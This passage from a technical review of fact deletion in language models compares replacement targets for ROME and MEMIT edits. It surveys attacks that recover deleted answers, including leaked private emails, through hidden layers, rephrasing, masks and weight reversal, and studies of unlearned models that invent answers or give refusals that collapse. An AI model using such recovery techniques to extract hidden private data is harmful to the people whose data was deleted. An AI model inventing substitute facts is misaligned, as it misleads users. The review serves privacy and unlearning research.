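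The rates are also hard to interpret as risks, because Patil and colleagues give no baseline for guessing. Each CounterFact relation has about 60 possible answers, so someone who named 20 at random, without using any model, would be right about a third of the time. The hidden-layer attacks can do worse than this because they choose from the whole vocabulary, including words like "the". If the answer were a city, a sensible attacker would discard every other word and use the freed guesses on more cities. An attacker's chance of success could therefore be higher than the 1.7% reported for maximum entropy.

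The single-guess result is better evidence that a trace of the deleted answer survives. With B = 1, the probability delta attack recovered 18% of the answers after a "dummy" edit, while a random guess among 60 options would be right less than 2% of the time. A leak of that size would be serious for a phone number or an address, which an attacker would have almost no chance of guessing blindly.

The rates for fact erasure and the two hidden-layer losses all correspond to whole numbers of facts out of 587, but most of the rates for the other three targets don't, so those rows may come from slightly different samples. This could affect the small gaps in the table, but not the gap between 22% and 99%.

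### Where the order changes

The next table gives the hidden-layer results for other combinations of model, editor and dataset. Each cell shows the percentage of deleted answers recovered by head projection, followed by the percentage recovered by probability delta. Patil and colleagues tested "I don't know" only with ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, so it isn't in the table.

| Replacement target | GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | Llama-2, ROME, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact |
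|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 99 / 99 | 21 / 45 | 90 / 81 | 65 / 63 | 100 / 100 |
| "dummy" | 67 / 73 | 37 / 59 | 89 / 88 | 62 / 63 | 28 / 34 |
| Fact erasure | 39 / 46 | 41 / 44 | 43 / 42 | 16 / 26 | 36 / 41 |
| Head-projection loss | 19 / 38 | 31 / 57 | 54 / 72 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 41 |
| Maximum entropy | 34 / 39 | 3 / 2 | 40 / 38 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 41 |

A false answer isn't always the worst target. With ROME on zsRE, it leaks the deleted answer less than "dummy" does (20.7% against 36.8% for head projection). On GPT-2 XL, "dummy" leaks less than fact erasure.

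Maximum entropy also loses most of its advantage when the editor is MEMIT. It leaves between 34% and 40% of the answers recoverable, and on zsRE it is barely better than fact erasure. Anyone who deletes facts in bulk would probably use MEMIT or a related method, so the MEMIT results may matter more in practice than the ROME results.

The GPT-2 XL rates may be unreliable. The rates for the head-projection loss and maximum entropy are the same to two decimal places for both attacks, which could be a copying error. One of the false-answer rates is 99.99%, which would require a sample of more than 6,000 facts.

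### Why the targets might differ

Patil and colleagues measured these differences but didn't test what causes them. One plausible explanation is that the head-projection and maximum-entropy losses act on the middle layers, while the others act only on the final output.

This doesn't explain why "dummy" leaks less than "I don't know", since both act on the output alone. Perhaps the distance between the old value and the new one matters. "Paris" and "Seattle" are both cities, so replacing one with the other may require only a small change to the value, and the new value may keep every city's probability high in the middle layers. "I don't know" can follow many contexts, but "dummy" is a very unlikely continuation, so the edit may have to make a larger change to produce it, which would leave less of the old information in place.

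The CounterFact results fit this idea, but the low false-answer rate for ROME on zsRE doesn't, unless the false answers in zsRE are less similar to the true ones. A simple test would be to measure the length of the residual for each target.

MEMIT may do worse because it tends to fall short of the requested value. Stage one may find a vector that flattens the middle layers, but the edited matrix then returns a different vector. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may itself make the model more vulnerable, or that MEMIT may simply make weaker edits.

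Differences in edit strength also complicate the comparison between targets. On Llama-2, the rewrite score was only 74.6 for "dummy" and 75.1 for the false answer, against 98.5 for fact erasure and 99.3 for maximum entropy. The targets with the weaker edits also leaked most. Patil and colleagues wrote in the preprint that ROME was less effective on Llama-2 than on GPT-J, but the published version omits this remark. The scores aren't fully comparable, since they measure how much the new word's probability rose for "dummy" and how much the old answer's probability fell for fact erasure. Even so, part of Llama-2's 62% leakage after "dummy" probably occurred because the edit only partly worked.

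Weak edits can't explain all of the leakage. With ROME on GPT-J, the false answer had a rewrite score of 99.3, and the attacks still recovered nearly every deleted answer. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, "dummy" scored 99.95, and the attacks recovered 87% of the deleted answers. A high rewrite score is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers no longer contain the answer. A fair comparison would match the targets on the same measure, such as the remaining probability of the true answer, before running the attacks.

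### Asking the question another way

After ROME edits, the rephrasing attack recovered between 20% and 33% of the CounterFact answers, depending on the target, compared with 76% from the unchanged model. Maximum entropy almost stopped the hidden-layer attacks but did no better than "dummy" against rephrasing. The false answer had the lowest recovery rate, although the difference between it and fact erasure is small enough to be chance.

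The model and the editor affected recovery more than the target did. With MEMIT, rephrasing recovered 34% to 51% of the CounterFact answers. On Llama-2 with ROME, it recovered more than half for every target, while on GPT-2 XL it recovered only 3% to 6%.

The update formula helps explain why changing the target doesn't solve the problem. A rephrased prompt can change the key by putting different words before the subject. The edit then applies only part of the residual to the new key, whatever the target.

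Suppose the rephrased key receives 60% of it. With an old value of (2, 0) and a requested value of (0, 1), the matrix returns

$$(2,0) + 0.6\,(-2,1) = (0.8,\,0.6)$$

so 40% of the "Seattle" component remains. Requesting (0, 5) instead would strengthen the new answer but leave the same 0.8. Only a target that overshoots, such as (−2, 0), would remove the rest. Fact erasure does reward overshooting, which may be why it leaks less than "dummy" under rephrasing. Overshooting also has a cost, because neighbouring keys receive their share of the larger change.

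Even if the subject comes first and the key stays the same, the wording after the subject can differ. Stage one optimizes the value for one wording of the question. If the edit used "is in", the loss doesn't measure whether "is located in the country of" brings the answer back.

Repeated sampling can recover an answer that rarely appears in a single sample. If the true answer still has a 1.7% chance of appearing in each of 20 independent samples, it will appear in at least one of them 29% of the time, which is the rate for "dummy".

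To defend against rephrasing, Patil and colleagues applied fact erasure to the original prompt and five paraphrases at once. This worked when the attacker used those exact paraphrases, but new ones recovered 29.3% of the answers, compared with 22.8% for ordinary fact erasure. Answers also became easier to recover from the hidden layers, where the success rate of head projection rose from 22% to 56%. One vector now had to suit six prompts, which may have made it harder to remove the fact thoroughly. A more aggressive edit reduced recovery through rephrasing but badly damaged neighbouring facts.

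### Later tests of the same targets

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Patil, Sung and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used LoRA fine-tuning instead of a closed-form edit, so the results show whether the targets rank in the same order under a gradient-based method. The table gives the percentage of answers recovered within 20 guesses. For the middle column, they fine-tuned the edited model on unrelated data before running the head projection attack.

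| Replacement target | Head projection | Head projection after fine-tuning | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or refusal string | 77.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| False answer | 42.3 | 46.8 | 42.5 |
| Fact erasure | 30.0 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 18.5 | 25.3 | 40.2 |
| Head-projection loss | 3.6 | 12.1 | 10.1 |

The two losses that act on the middle layers again leak least to head projection, but their order has reversed. Using the false answer as the target now leaks less than using the empty string. Fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back some deleted answers for every target, which is worrying because developers routinely fine-tune models after editing them.

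Here the target also seems to affect leakage under rephrasing, with rates from 10% to 79%. The 79% figure, for the empty string, is doubtful because a second table in the same paper reports 34.3% for what appears to be the same test. The lower figure would make the empty string one of the better targets. The head-projection loss leaks least in both tables.

The paper suggests that uncertainty conceals an answer better, and that the other targets may push the answer's probability so low that it stands out. This could help an attacker who searches for unusually improbable words, but the head projection attack searches for the most probable ones. Edit strength seems at least as likely an explanation, since the head-projection loss removed 99.9% of the true answer's probability and maximum entropy removed 88.3%.

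*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) tested three of the objectives on private data, including email addresses that GPT-J and Llama-3-8B had memorised and invented social security numbers that the researchers had taught them. It compared maximum entropy and the head-projection loss with a version of MEMIT that lowers the probability of the true answer, which amounts to fact erasure. The researchers deleted 50 to about 100 items at once.

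Their attack is also stricter. It checks the 100 most probable and the 100 least probable tokens at every layer, so an answer pushed to the bottom of the ranking counts as exposed. The score runs from 0 to 100, and here a higher score means better protection.

| Objective | GPT-J, numbers | GPT-J, emails | Llama-3, numbers | Llama-3, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the true answer's probability (MEMIT) | 97.5 | 79.6 | 30.7 | 63.6 |
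| Head-projection loss | 80.2 | 82.6 | 3.1 | 64.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 32.9 | 35.0 | 5.2 | 69.8 |

On GPT-J, maximum entropy goes from the best objective to clearly the worst, but its edits hadn't removed the answer even from the model's final output. Ashuach and colleagues also scored how well each method hides the answer there, and maximum entropy scored 32.9 and 34.6, almost the same as in the table. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a successful maximum-entropy edit leaves traces in the middle layers. They do suggest that the objective is hard to apply to many facts at once.

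REVS, the method Ashuach and colleagues propose, moves the answer's tokens down to a set rank in the vocabulary, such as around 2,600th out of GPT-J's 50,400, instead of naming a replacement or flattening the distribution. It adjusts individual columns of the weight matrix, so it isn't a least-squares edit. On GPT-J, it scored 99.1 for the numbers and 81.1 for the emails. A middling rank keeps the tokens away from both ends of the list, which this attack searches, although an attacker who knew the chosen rank could search there too.

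### Suppressed or erased

These attacks work only if some trace of the old fact survives the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that a trace normally does survive edits made with ROME and MEMIT. They studied edits that write false answers from CounterFact into GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5.

A single trained mask switches off a small part of the edited weights, usually under 10%. When it was applied to edits outside its training data, the model went back to preferring the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. The mask contains nothing specific to those facts, so most of the information about the old answers must still have been in the model.

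Holmov and colleagues also used the logit lens to separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs. The edit adds a strong signal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers gives that signal too much weight, while the later MLPs behave much as they did before the edit. On this account, the model gives the new answer because the signal for it is stronger than the signal for the old one.

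Holmov and colleagues' result fits the near-total leakage that Patil and colleagues found after edits that wrote in false answers. It also suggests that no replacement target can erase traces of the fact from the unedited layers. Even if a maximum-entropy value cancelled those layers' contribution, the answer could return if something later disrupted the cancellation. Holmov and colleagues tested only false answers, so nobody yet knows whether the same mask would bring back answers after a "dummy" or maximum-entropy edit.

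*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares targets for a related unlearning method that isn't a closed-form edit. The method steers a model's hidden states along a chosen direction, which can be random or associated with truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. Attacks that changed the weights, such as fine-tuning and pruning, often restored the model's accuracy on the forgotten subjects to near its original level, whichever direction was used.

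## Which target makes the model invent answers

Most people who ask an edited model about a deleted fact aren't attackers, and they care about the reply, which can go wrong in three ways. The model may state a wrong answer as fact. It may refuse to answer, then stop refusing when the user repeats the question or asks it in another format. Or it may produce meaningless text, such as one word repeated until the reply ends.

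A false-answer target deliberately makes the model misinform the user with an invented answer, such as "Paris". Fact erasure doesn't specify a replacement answer, so a fluent model has to guess. A refusal target avoids both problems for the question used in the edit, but other wordings may not trigger the refusal because stage one fits it to that question's wording. The target "Dummy" is deliberately meaningless. With a flat target, the model may produce random words, guess or decline, depending on which model is edited.

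### Guessing is the default

Models also invent answers about facts they never learned. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on a set of invented contracts, leaving some out. When they asked the model for the effective date of an omitted contract, it answered 05-09-2002 instead of the true date, 06-02-1998. The model had probably learned from the other contracts to answer such questions with a date.

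This matters because a popular score for unlearning, forget quality, rewards resemblance to a model that never saw the deleted facts. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, compared several gradient-based methods on invented authors. The best forget quality, 0.89, went to ULD, which subtracts the word scores of a small assistant model trained on the facts to forget. Asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born, the ULD model answered London instead of Brussels. Tan and colleagues' own method, which reduces attention to the words that carry a fact, scored only 0.17 and answered "Nobody knows." Anyone who picks a method by forget quality may therefore be selecting for invention. (Strictly, "Nobody knows" is also false, because it is a claim about the world and not about the model.)

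GPT-4 judged how often each method hallucinated. The paper's own method did so on 0% of the original questions and 7% of reworded ones. But a reply counted as a hallucination only if it was both wrong and coherent, so a model that produced only nonsense would also score 0%.

### Testing whether a model admits what it has lost

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose a standard that covers all three failures. An honestly unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on retained knowledge. It has really forgotten the deleted knowledge, admits that it doesn't know, and continues to admit this when the question changes. They call a reply dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the deleted knowledge, makes up a substitute, or gives a refusal that disappears under rewording or mild follow-up. Every successful false-answer edit fails this standard because it makes the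 model give a made-up substitute.

They tested models on WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions related to weapons, in three ways:

- They asked open questions and counted refusals.
- After each refusal, they asked whether the model was really sure it didn't know, and allowed only "yes" or "no".
- They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. As a control, they replaced it with "I like the weather in California."

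Most of the methods they tested use gradient descent, and the most important here is RMU. It trains the model on texts about the unwanted subject and pushes the hidden states at one layer towards a random vector u:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - c\,u\|^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the t-th of T tokens, and c sets the length of the target. A second term keeps hidden states for ordinary text unchanged. RMU removes knowledge well, but a random vector doesn't specify any reply. In one example, the RMU model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks.

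Gu and colleagues propose ReVa, which replaces the random vector with a direction that represents refusal. They give an RMU model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain, and instruct it to admit ignorance. They use the average hidden state just before the reply as the new target. They then train only MLP output matrices, the kind ROME edits, for about six minutes.

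The table gives their results for Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, in per cent. BLUR is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Refuses an open question | Refuses and keeps to it after the follow-up | Picks "I don't know" in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
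| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 7.2 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 9.2 |

Models edited with methods that don't specify a reply almost never refuse to answer. Sun and colleagues' flattened Llama model mostly declined, but they had tuned it to do so. Zephyr may have rarely declined to answer even before the edit.

None of these columns shows how often a model invents answers. For example, the RMU model answered 98.6% of the open questions, but those answers include correct ones, wrong ones and nonsense in unknown proportions.

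ReVa clearly makes the model refuse open questions more often, but this behavior hardly carries over to multiple choice, where the model picks "I don't know" 7.2% of the time (3.2% according to the appendix). Picking an option at random would give 20%.

The follow-up test also gives full marks to a model that answers "yes" to everything, because "yes" counts as keeping to the refusal. Asking half the time whether the model does know the answer would control for this. "No" counts as abandoning the refusal, even though the model hasn't revealed or invented an answer. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

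Two other results show that an "I don't know" can be misleading. Refusal training without RMU lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model (identified as Llama 3 in one part of the paper and Qwen 3 in another) only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model had learned to decline some questions but kept the knowledge. After NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the original answers, the same model picked "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the sentence about Californian weather about as often (71.1%).

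### Refusals that depend on the format

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3 and Mistral to decline questions about famous people. To see how far this training carries over from one question format to another, they measured the average probability of the true answer in four. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice tests cover the same facts as the ordinary questions, and the spelling test repeats those questions but asks for the answer letter by letter. The table gives these probabilities as percentages and includes ROCR, a closed-form edit that they propose.

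| Format | Llama 3, before | Refusal training | ROCR | Mistral, before | Refusal training | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 46.1 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 64.0 | 42.8 | 26.3 |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 51.1 | 31.3 | 73.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 67.4 | 54.0 | 68.2 | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| Spelled out | 42.5 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.3 |

On Llama 3, refusal training cut the probability of the true answer by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank and 6% for multiple choice. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten the facts would score about 25%.

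ROCR (Rank-One Concept Redirection) uses AlphaEdit's projection but skips the search for a new value. If $h_f$ is the average hidden state for the person to forget and $h_t$ that for another subject, the new value is

$$v^* = v + (h_t - h_f)$$

After ROCR redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. ROCR suppresses the true answer more evenly across question formats than refusal training does, probably because the edit takes effect wherever King's name appears. For the same reason, it can make everything the model writes about King false. The invented answers don't always match the new subject. When Ye and colleagues redirected King to the video game Minecraft, the model called King a physicist.

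The comparison in the table changes both the target and the editor. A separate test kept ROCR as the editor and tried two other targets, a vector trained to produce refusals and random noise. The refusal vector did best on ordinary questions but varied more across formats, and noise did slightly worse than both the refusal vector and the original target. This is rare evidence of how the target affects a closed-form edit across formats. But the test measured only the probability of the true answer, so it can't show which target led to the most invented answers.

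### How much applies to closed-form edits

RMU and ReVa train on texts about a whole field, whereas a closed-form edit changes the value for a named subject. The failure rates above are therefore weak evidence of how often a ROME or MEMIT deletion would go wrong. The cause of the guessing should be the same, though, because it depends on the objective and not on how the weights change.

The weakness of refusals probably carries over only partly to closed-form edits. Refusal training can teach a model to link a type of question to a stock phrase, whereas a closed-form edit depends on the subject's key, so changing the format should do less to bring the fact back. But stage one makes "I don't know" likely after one prompt, and its loss doesn't make the model likely to pick the letter of an "I don't know" option in a multiple-choice question. In a format like this, the fact may stay suppressed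 while the refusal never appears, which leaves the model to guess.

LUNAR suggests that a closed-form edit could also steer a model towards refusal. Shen and colleagues add one fixed vector to the MLP outputs for the deleted questions. The vector is the average output for prompts that the model already declines, minus the average for the deleted questions. They derive a least-squares solution for the new matrix but use gradient descent instead, because the solution requires a large matrix inversion. MEMIT routinely performs an inversion of that size, so this step shouldn't rule out the closed-form solution.

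After LUNAR deleted contract facts from Llama-2, the model's replies scored 0.68 for similarity to a list of good refusals, compared with 0.52 for DPO and 0.36 for the model that had never seen the contracts. Rewording the questions brought back almost none of the true answers. However, adding a fixed vector to the old value doesn't remove what was there, as with the value (2, 3) in the earlier example. Subtracting the vector recovered little, which the LUNAR paper attributes partly to training that never quite reached its target. An exact solution might lose that protection.

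Nobody appears to have published a hallucination rate for models after ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit deletions. The usual scores, including those of Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, check only whether the true answer is gone, so a wrong city, a refusal and a string of nonsense can all pass. The human ratings that Li and colleagues collected are an exception.

The closest evidence is a set of sample outputs from Hossain and Kagal, who used ROME to make 400 edits to Llama-2. With "dummy" as the target, the model repeated the word. With a false answer, which should have led it to invent facts, it mostly produced nonsense such as "the the elements". Its output was just as incoherent with their longer avoidant answer. Accuracy at reproducing the requested reply was 98.5% for "dummy", 4.6% for the false answer and 9.0% for the avoidant one. Hossain and Kagal blame the number of edits and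 the complexity of the longer targets. A single edit with "Paris" as the target would probably give quite different results.

A direct test would be easy to run. Someone could use the same editor to delete the same facts with each target, ask about those facts in several question formats, and sort the replies into true answers, wrong answers, refusals and nonsense.

### Leaving it to instruction tuning

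Wang and colleagues argue that later instruction tuning could address the answers a model invents after a LAW edit by teaching it to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but they didn't test this.

Such tuning would have to teach the model which facts it lacks. Whoever ran the deletion has the list, so they could train the model to refuse questions about the deleted facts. Gu and colleagues did something close to this when they added refusal training after RMU. The model then refused 63% of the open questions, but maintained only about two-fifths of those refusals after the follow-up.

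Another way is to teach the model a general habit of declining when the answer is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, show why this is hard even without a deletion. In ten instruction-tuned models, they compared the score of the most likely first word of an answer with that of the most likely first word of a refusal. For a random pair of questions, one answerable and one not, the gap between the scores favoured answering more strongly on the answerable one 81% of the time. Yet the models still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages from 11% to 41% depending on the model. The parts of the network that favour answering act early, while the parts that favour declining act later and often too weakly.

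Deleted facts could be even harder to handle. Some earlier studies trace hallucinations to circuits that recognise familiar names. An edit that deletes the Space Needle's city from a model leaves the name familiar, so the model may treat a question about the city as answerable. This is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only unedited models.

Their results do support part of the reply, because they suggest that declining to answer is a skill developers can improve, separate from whether the model lacks the fact. A small classifier that reads the relevant parts of the network made the choice between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more accurate. Further tuning could bring deleted facts back, but such a classifier can't, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

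## Whether an outsider can tell that a fact was deleted

An edit can delete a fact and still leave signs of the deletion. An observer can infer from those signs that there was something to hide, and sometimes where to look for it. An attacker who can spot edited models can also run recovery attacks only on those models. An auditor checking whether a company honoured a deletion request, however, wants evidence that the deletion happened.

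The easiest way to find a deletion is to compare the model before and after it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes early work that used the difference between the two models' outputs to infer which data the developer had removed. The comparison would be even easier with ROME, because subtracting the original matrix from the edited one gives an update whose row vector depends on the subject's key and not on the replacement target. So no choice of target can hide the subject from somebody who kept a copy of the original weights.

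Most outsiders have only the edited model. They may see just its answers, or also its probabilities and hidden states, or the weights themselves.

### Signs in the answers

No study seems to have measured how well people can spot a closed-form deletion from the text alone, but we can infer some of it from the target. "Dummy" looks wrong immediately. A refusal is less conspicuous because chat models decline for many reasons, but a model that gives the Space Needle's height and architect and then doesn't know its city would look odd. Anyone could search for a stock sentence repeated across hundreds of subjects, so Li and colleagues' tailored refusals should be harder to find. A reader who doesn't know the truth can't tell from a false answer that a fact was deleted, which is the basis of the deniability argument.

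The measurements come from gradient-based methods. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to tell chat models from copies that had unlearned hazardous material. They tested NPO, which lowers the probability of the original answers, and RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector.

NPO was the easiest method to detect. On the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr, Chen and colleagues' classifiers identified it from the written answers 99% to 100% of the time, even when the questions were general knowledge unrelated to the deleted material. For RMU, accuracy on such questions was close to chance on Zephyr (54%, where guessing gives 50%), but higher on an eight-billion-parameter Llama (79%) and the 34-billion-parameter Yi (96%). With access to the activations just before the word scores, the classifiers generally exceeded 90% for RMU too.

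These results compare two training methods that each removed a whole field of knowledge. A single ROME edit mainly affects keys that resemble the edited one, so an outsider would probably learn little from asking unrelated questions, but might learn more after thousands of MEMIT edits.

An outsider who knows that a model has unlearned something may still not know what it unlearned. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could work this out, using a benchmark called FUMA. They used gradient-based training to make Llama-2 forget the answer to one question, then gave the attacker five candidate questions. When the attacker was GPT-4 and saw only the model's answers, it picked the right question 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

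An attacker with access to the weights did far better. Deepak and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate question would change the weights in a further training step, and compared the effect on the added LoRA matrices with the effect on the rest of the network. This method found the right question 99% of the time, and 98% of the time among 1,000 candidates. But it requires the added matrices to be separate from the rest of the network. When FUMA's attacker measured only the original layers, the rate was 33%. A closed-form edit adds no such matrices, so the 99% rate doesn't apply to it.

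### Unusually confident answers

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied closed-form edits directly. Their classifier labels each answer individually as coming from an edit or from the model's original training.

One study edited 1,000 facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with each of four editors. ROME and MEMIT compute their changes in closed form, while MEND and MALMEN use a separately trained network to predict them. The study kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded prompt. It trained a classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones, using just 126 facts, half of them edited. The classifier received the last layer's hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-word probabilities.

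The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged facts that are real edits) and recall (the share of edits that it flags).

| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
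| No edit (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

Closed-form edits were the easiest to detect, apparently because they made the model overconfident about the edited facts. In unedited GPT-J, the most probable next word had an average probability of around 0.3. Editing raised this probability for the edited facts, most of all with ROME and MEND, but MEND also raised it for other facts, which made its edits harder to detect. The overconfidence comes from stage one, which keeps raising the target's probability for as long as it runs.

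The attack doesn't require much access. For ROME and MEMIT, using only the ten highest probabilities lowered the F1 score by at most 4.4 points, so a service that displays those ten could be enough. The attacker also doesn't need to know any of the real edits. A classifier trained on edits to the public GPT-J scored 91.1 and 92.5 on ROME edits to a fine-tuned version of it. Youssef and colleagues did assume, however, that the attacker knows which editor the developer used.

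The attacker does need a list of facts to check, and the scores overstate how well the method would work where edited facts are rare, because half of the test facts were edited. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact, the precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 8.7% of unedited facts. If someone checked 10,000 facts of which ten were edited, it would flag about nine of the ten, along with some 870 others. A flag would therefore be weak evidence that a fact was edited, but the flagged facts would still be a useful shortlist for someone who plans to run recovery attacks on all of them.

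All of these edits wrote false or otherwise ordinary answers, so what follows about other targets is inference. "Dummy" and "I don't know" should be at least as easy to detect, since stage one raises their probability in the same way. The answer itself is a second clue. When Youssef and colleagues compared edited facts with unedited ones that had the same answer, the F1 score for MEMIT on GPT-J fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact, so part of the original success seems to come from recognising the answer. No true fact about a city has the answer "dummy", so this clue would always be available.

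A flat target would stand out for the opposite reason. Xu and colleagues found that a model that doesn't know a fact still gives some words higher probability than others, so a flat distribution would look unlike the response to any ordinary question. Fact erasure could leave a normal-looking top answer, but an attacker who checked every plausible city might identify the deleted answer because it was far less probable than the rest.

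Deepak and colleagues suggest that entropy-based targets or plausible alternatives might hide a deletion better, but they didn't test either. For a closed-form edit, both would probably need a limit on stage one. It should stop raising a false answer's probability once that answer is about as likely as an ordinary one. With a flat target, it should stop raising the entropy once it reaches the level the model shows for facts it never learned, as BLADE's loss allows.

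### Tracing what the edit wrote

An observer with the weights doesn't need a list of facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef and colleagues assume that the observer has the edited weights but not the original matrix or any hint about the fact. Their tracing method, EditScope, retrains part of the network to take an edited matrix and output the object that the edit wrote. The observer creates the training examples by editing the same model.

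They also tried to undo the edits. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction:

$$\hat W = \sigma_1 u_1 w_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 w_2^T + \dots$$

The singular values σ give the strength of each component, in descending order. A ROME update is a single component of this kind. If it is strong enough, it is among the first few terms of the sum, so a *bottom-rank approximation*, which leaves out the strongest terms, removes most of the edit and keeps most of the original matrix.

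The table gives the results for single edits as percentages. The third column shows how often EditScope identified the written object, and the fourth shows how often the approximation restored the first word of the original model's output.

| Editor | Model | Written object named | Original output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 96.5 | 80.0 |
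| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2.8 | 64 |

Tracing almost always fails on AlphaEdit edits. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the written object being less prominent in the weights. Reversal still works, but only after removing far more of the matrix. For Llama 3, the best result came from removing 2,162 components, over half the total, from every edited layer. The researchers found no loss of general ability after reversing ROME edits to Llama 3, but that test removed only 15 components.

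The last column probably overstates how many facts come back. It reports the best of many settings, and an attacker who didn't know the original outputs couldn't tell which setting was best. It also counts a fact as restored whenever the first word matches the original output. In one success, the reversal made GPT-2 XL place the Greek army's headquarters in "Athens, Greece" again instead of Glasgow. But for a question about a writer's death, Llama 3 originally continued with "the age of 70" and after the reversal with "the age of 88", which counts as restored because both begin with "the".

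### What this means for deletion

These edits wrote false objects from CounterFact and a similar dataset, so we can again only infer how tracing and reversal would work on deletions. Tracing an empty target would produce only "dummy", which would not reveal the deleted fact. It would show that the edit was a deletion, whereas "Paris" could also come from an ordinary correction. Reversal is the bigger threat because it removes whatever the edit wrote without using the target, so it could restore a fact that had been replaced with "dummy".

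The target may affect how easily this works. The strength of a ROME update is the length of the residual multiplied by a factor that depends only on the key and C. In the two-dimensional example, that factor is 1, so moving the old value (2, 0) to (0, 1) gives an update of strength 2.2, and moving it to (0, 5) gives one of strength 5.4. The second update is more likely to be among the strongest components, where an observer can find and remove it. If "dummy" leaks less to the logit lens than "Paris" because it requires a larger change, as seemed likely from the leakage results, then an edit that writes "dummy" may also be easier to reverse from the weights.

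Deepak and colleagues report a similar tension for gradient-based unlearning, where longer training made the deleted question easier to identify. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it.

ZeroUnlearn's deletions could be especially easy to trace, even though it uses an empty target, because its projector guarantees forgetting in the edited layer by stopping the matrix from producing any output along the old values. In the toy example, this left the first row of the matrix at zero, and the first axis is the direction of the deleted value, (2, 0). A trained matrix would rarely have a missing direction like this, and anyone with the weights can compute it. After one deletion, the missing direction is the old value, apart from its length and sign. After 50 deletions, the missing directions mix the 50 old values, but an attacker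 could still test whether a guessed answer lies in the space they span. Nobody appears to have tested whether deletions can be traced this way.

### One target for a thousand facts

Youssef and colleagues expected edits that share a subject, relation or object to produce similar updates. To test this for relations, they trained a simple classifier to predict from an edited matrix which of 30 relations the edit concerned. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the objects that the edits write, since edits to a person's mother tongue all write the name of a language.

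A deletion list with an empty target goes further, because every edit writes the same thing. MEMIT's formula shows what could follow. Suppose the residuals of n deleted facts all contain the same vector r̄, the part that makes "dummy" likely. These parts add up to a single component in the weights:

$$\Delta_{\text{shared}} = \bar r\,(k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n)^T\left(C + KK^T\right)^{-1}$$

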